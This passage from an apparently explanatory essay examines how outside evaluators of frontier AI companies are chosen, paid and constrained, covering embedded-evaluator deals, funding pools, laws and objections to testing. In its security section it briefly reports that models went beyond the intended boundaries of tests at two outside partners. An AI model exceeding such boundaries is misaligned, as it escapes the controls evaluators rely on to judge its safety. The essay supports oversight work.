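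METR accepts no payment for such work, although it does take free access and computing credits from developers (METR's *Featured Research*). Even an unpaid evaluator can have a reason to soften its reports. Suppose it hopes to carry out ten more assessments at a company, and a harsh report would raise its chance of being excluded from them by 20 percentage points. Publishing the report would lose it two assessments on average. An evaluator that cares only about safety may therefore soften its wording, believing that two more assessments will do more good than one blunt paragraph.

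The problem is worse when an evaluator relies on a single developer. Of the 16 releases on Apollo's list, 12 are OpenAI's. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn about dependence on regular contracts from one company. They also worry about evaluators who hold shares from a former job at an AI company or hope to work for one later.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If a law required such investigations, evaluators wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

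### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

The companies offered less generous terms in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position.

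A week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the main terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with its four agreements, one of which places six people from Apollo at OpenAI for four months.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
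|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, documents and staff, much as for an employee | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Limits | No customer data or legally privileged material, and normally no model architecture | No Slack, and restrictions on which staff Apollo can talk to |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require redactions in narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
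| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The rule about conversations matters because records may not show that a manager shortened a test or ignored a warning. OpenAI can prevent publication of such a statement by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know that information is missing.

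In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. METR can set its own priorities within one training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

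OpenAI calls this a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions. That information would be much closer to what an outsider needs to know about conflicts between testers and approvers.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may also make its staff less willing to talk to outside evaluators. Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with these evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account. Either way, employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably say less.

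Anthropic has three tiers of terms for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. New evaluators may well make more mistakes, but this arrangement gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic while it writes.

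### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

In a public letter, evaluators ask for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions for their work. They also argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the company they assess. More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the letter. METR has separately asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

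Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, access, freedom to publish and independence, including financial independence from the developer. Its first named evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, fits that description badly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough that the audit fee may not matter to it, but it could lose much more if the wider partnership suffered.

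A shared pool would weaken this link. Each developer would pay a fixed amount, and an independent body would use the money to hire evaluators. The body would also have to assign the evaluators itself, as the researchers did in the Gujarat trial. Otherwise, developers could direct the pool's money to the most lenient evaluators.

Industries have organised joint inspections before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV bodies. Unlike current AI evaluators, an inspector that also insures a boiler pays when it misses a fault.

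Developers and the public also need a way to tell a brief check from a deep one. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, has proposed four assurance levels for audits of frontier developers. They range from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. With these levels, a two-week test of a finished model could not pass for a full audit. The higher levels would require access to internal records and often to the model's inner workings, so they make most sense when a release decision depends on the findings.

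### Promises, a standards body and the law

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). President Trump calls the one-page document "morally binding", but it doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could hire a friendly auditor for a week and claim to have complied.

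Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it through fees, but most must join to do business with the public, and a federal agency oversees it. An AI body that developers could leave after a bad result would have much less authority.

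Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Rivals have the necessary skill and no reason to be lenient. But they benefit when a competitor's release is delayed, so they might exaggerate small faults or keep asking for more tests. They would also learn a lot about each other's products.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of frontier model developers from 2028. Requiring an audit doesn't by itself make the auditor independent, as the false readings in Gujarat showed. Annual audits are also infrequent for this industry. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months, so an annual audit would be more useful for checking how the company makes decisions than for checking each model.

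The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for qualified independent evaluators, appointed by the developers themselves, to test the models that pose the greatest risks. It exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and developers who look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exemption is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it leaves developers with little reason to help train more.

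California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. If developers could choose among certifiers, the certifiers would have a reason to compete on leniency, and the attorney general would need to watch them closely. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It addresses auditors' conduct more than who hires them. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators.

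| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | What a developer could do after an unwelcome report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Reduce or end access |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Hire someone else next time |
| CAISI's voluntary tests | The government | Taxpayers | Stop offering models |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Choose another auditor |
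| EU code of practice | The developer | Usually the developer | Appoint someone else for the next model |
| Shared pool with assigned evaluators | An independent body | All developers | Complain to the body, but not replace the evaluator |

### Objections to outside testing

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He says they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He is right about rare problems, but a small team can find common ones if it, and not the company, chooses which test records to sample. If 1 per cent of the company's records contain a serious irregularity, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, compared with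 3 per cent if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

More money will help with the shortage of evaluators, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But testing methods remain limited even with more staff. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative outside the specific settings of the tests. Evaluators who can see training records and how a model is used inside the company have more evidence than those who can only test the finished model.

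Security is a fair concern. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The same month, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. Having evaluators work on the developer's own computers reduces the risk of theft. Anthropic also requires METR to keep the embedded team's work from other METR staff.

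Some other precautions would damage the evaluation. According to Reuters, negotiators discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, which would discourage staff from speaking freely. They also discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also reduce the already small supply of available evaluators and tie each one more closely to a single developer.

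Critics of government review worry most about delay. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that innovation could slow to Washington's speed. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to finish within days or weeks. Carvao thinks Congress should set time limits and define which systems and risks a review covers. Embedded evaluators can cause less delay than a review at the end because they can start while the model is in training.

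Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, warns that evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise". She told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless the company must also fix what they find and someone is clearly responsible for doing so. OpenAI took a step in this direction in 2025, when outsiders reviewed its methods for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. An approver could require companies to respond to every outside evaluation in writing in the same way, and refuse to consider a release until the responses were complete.
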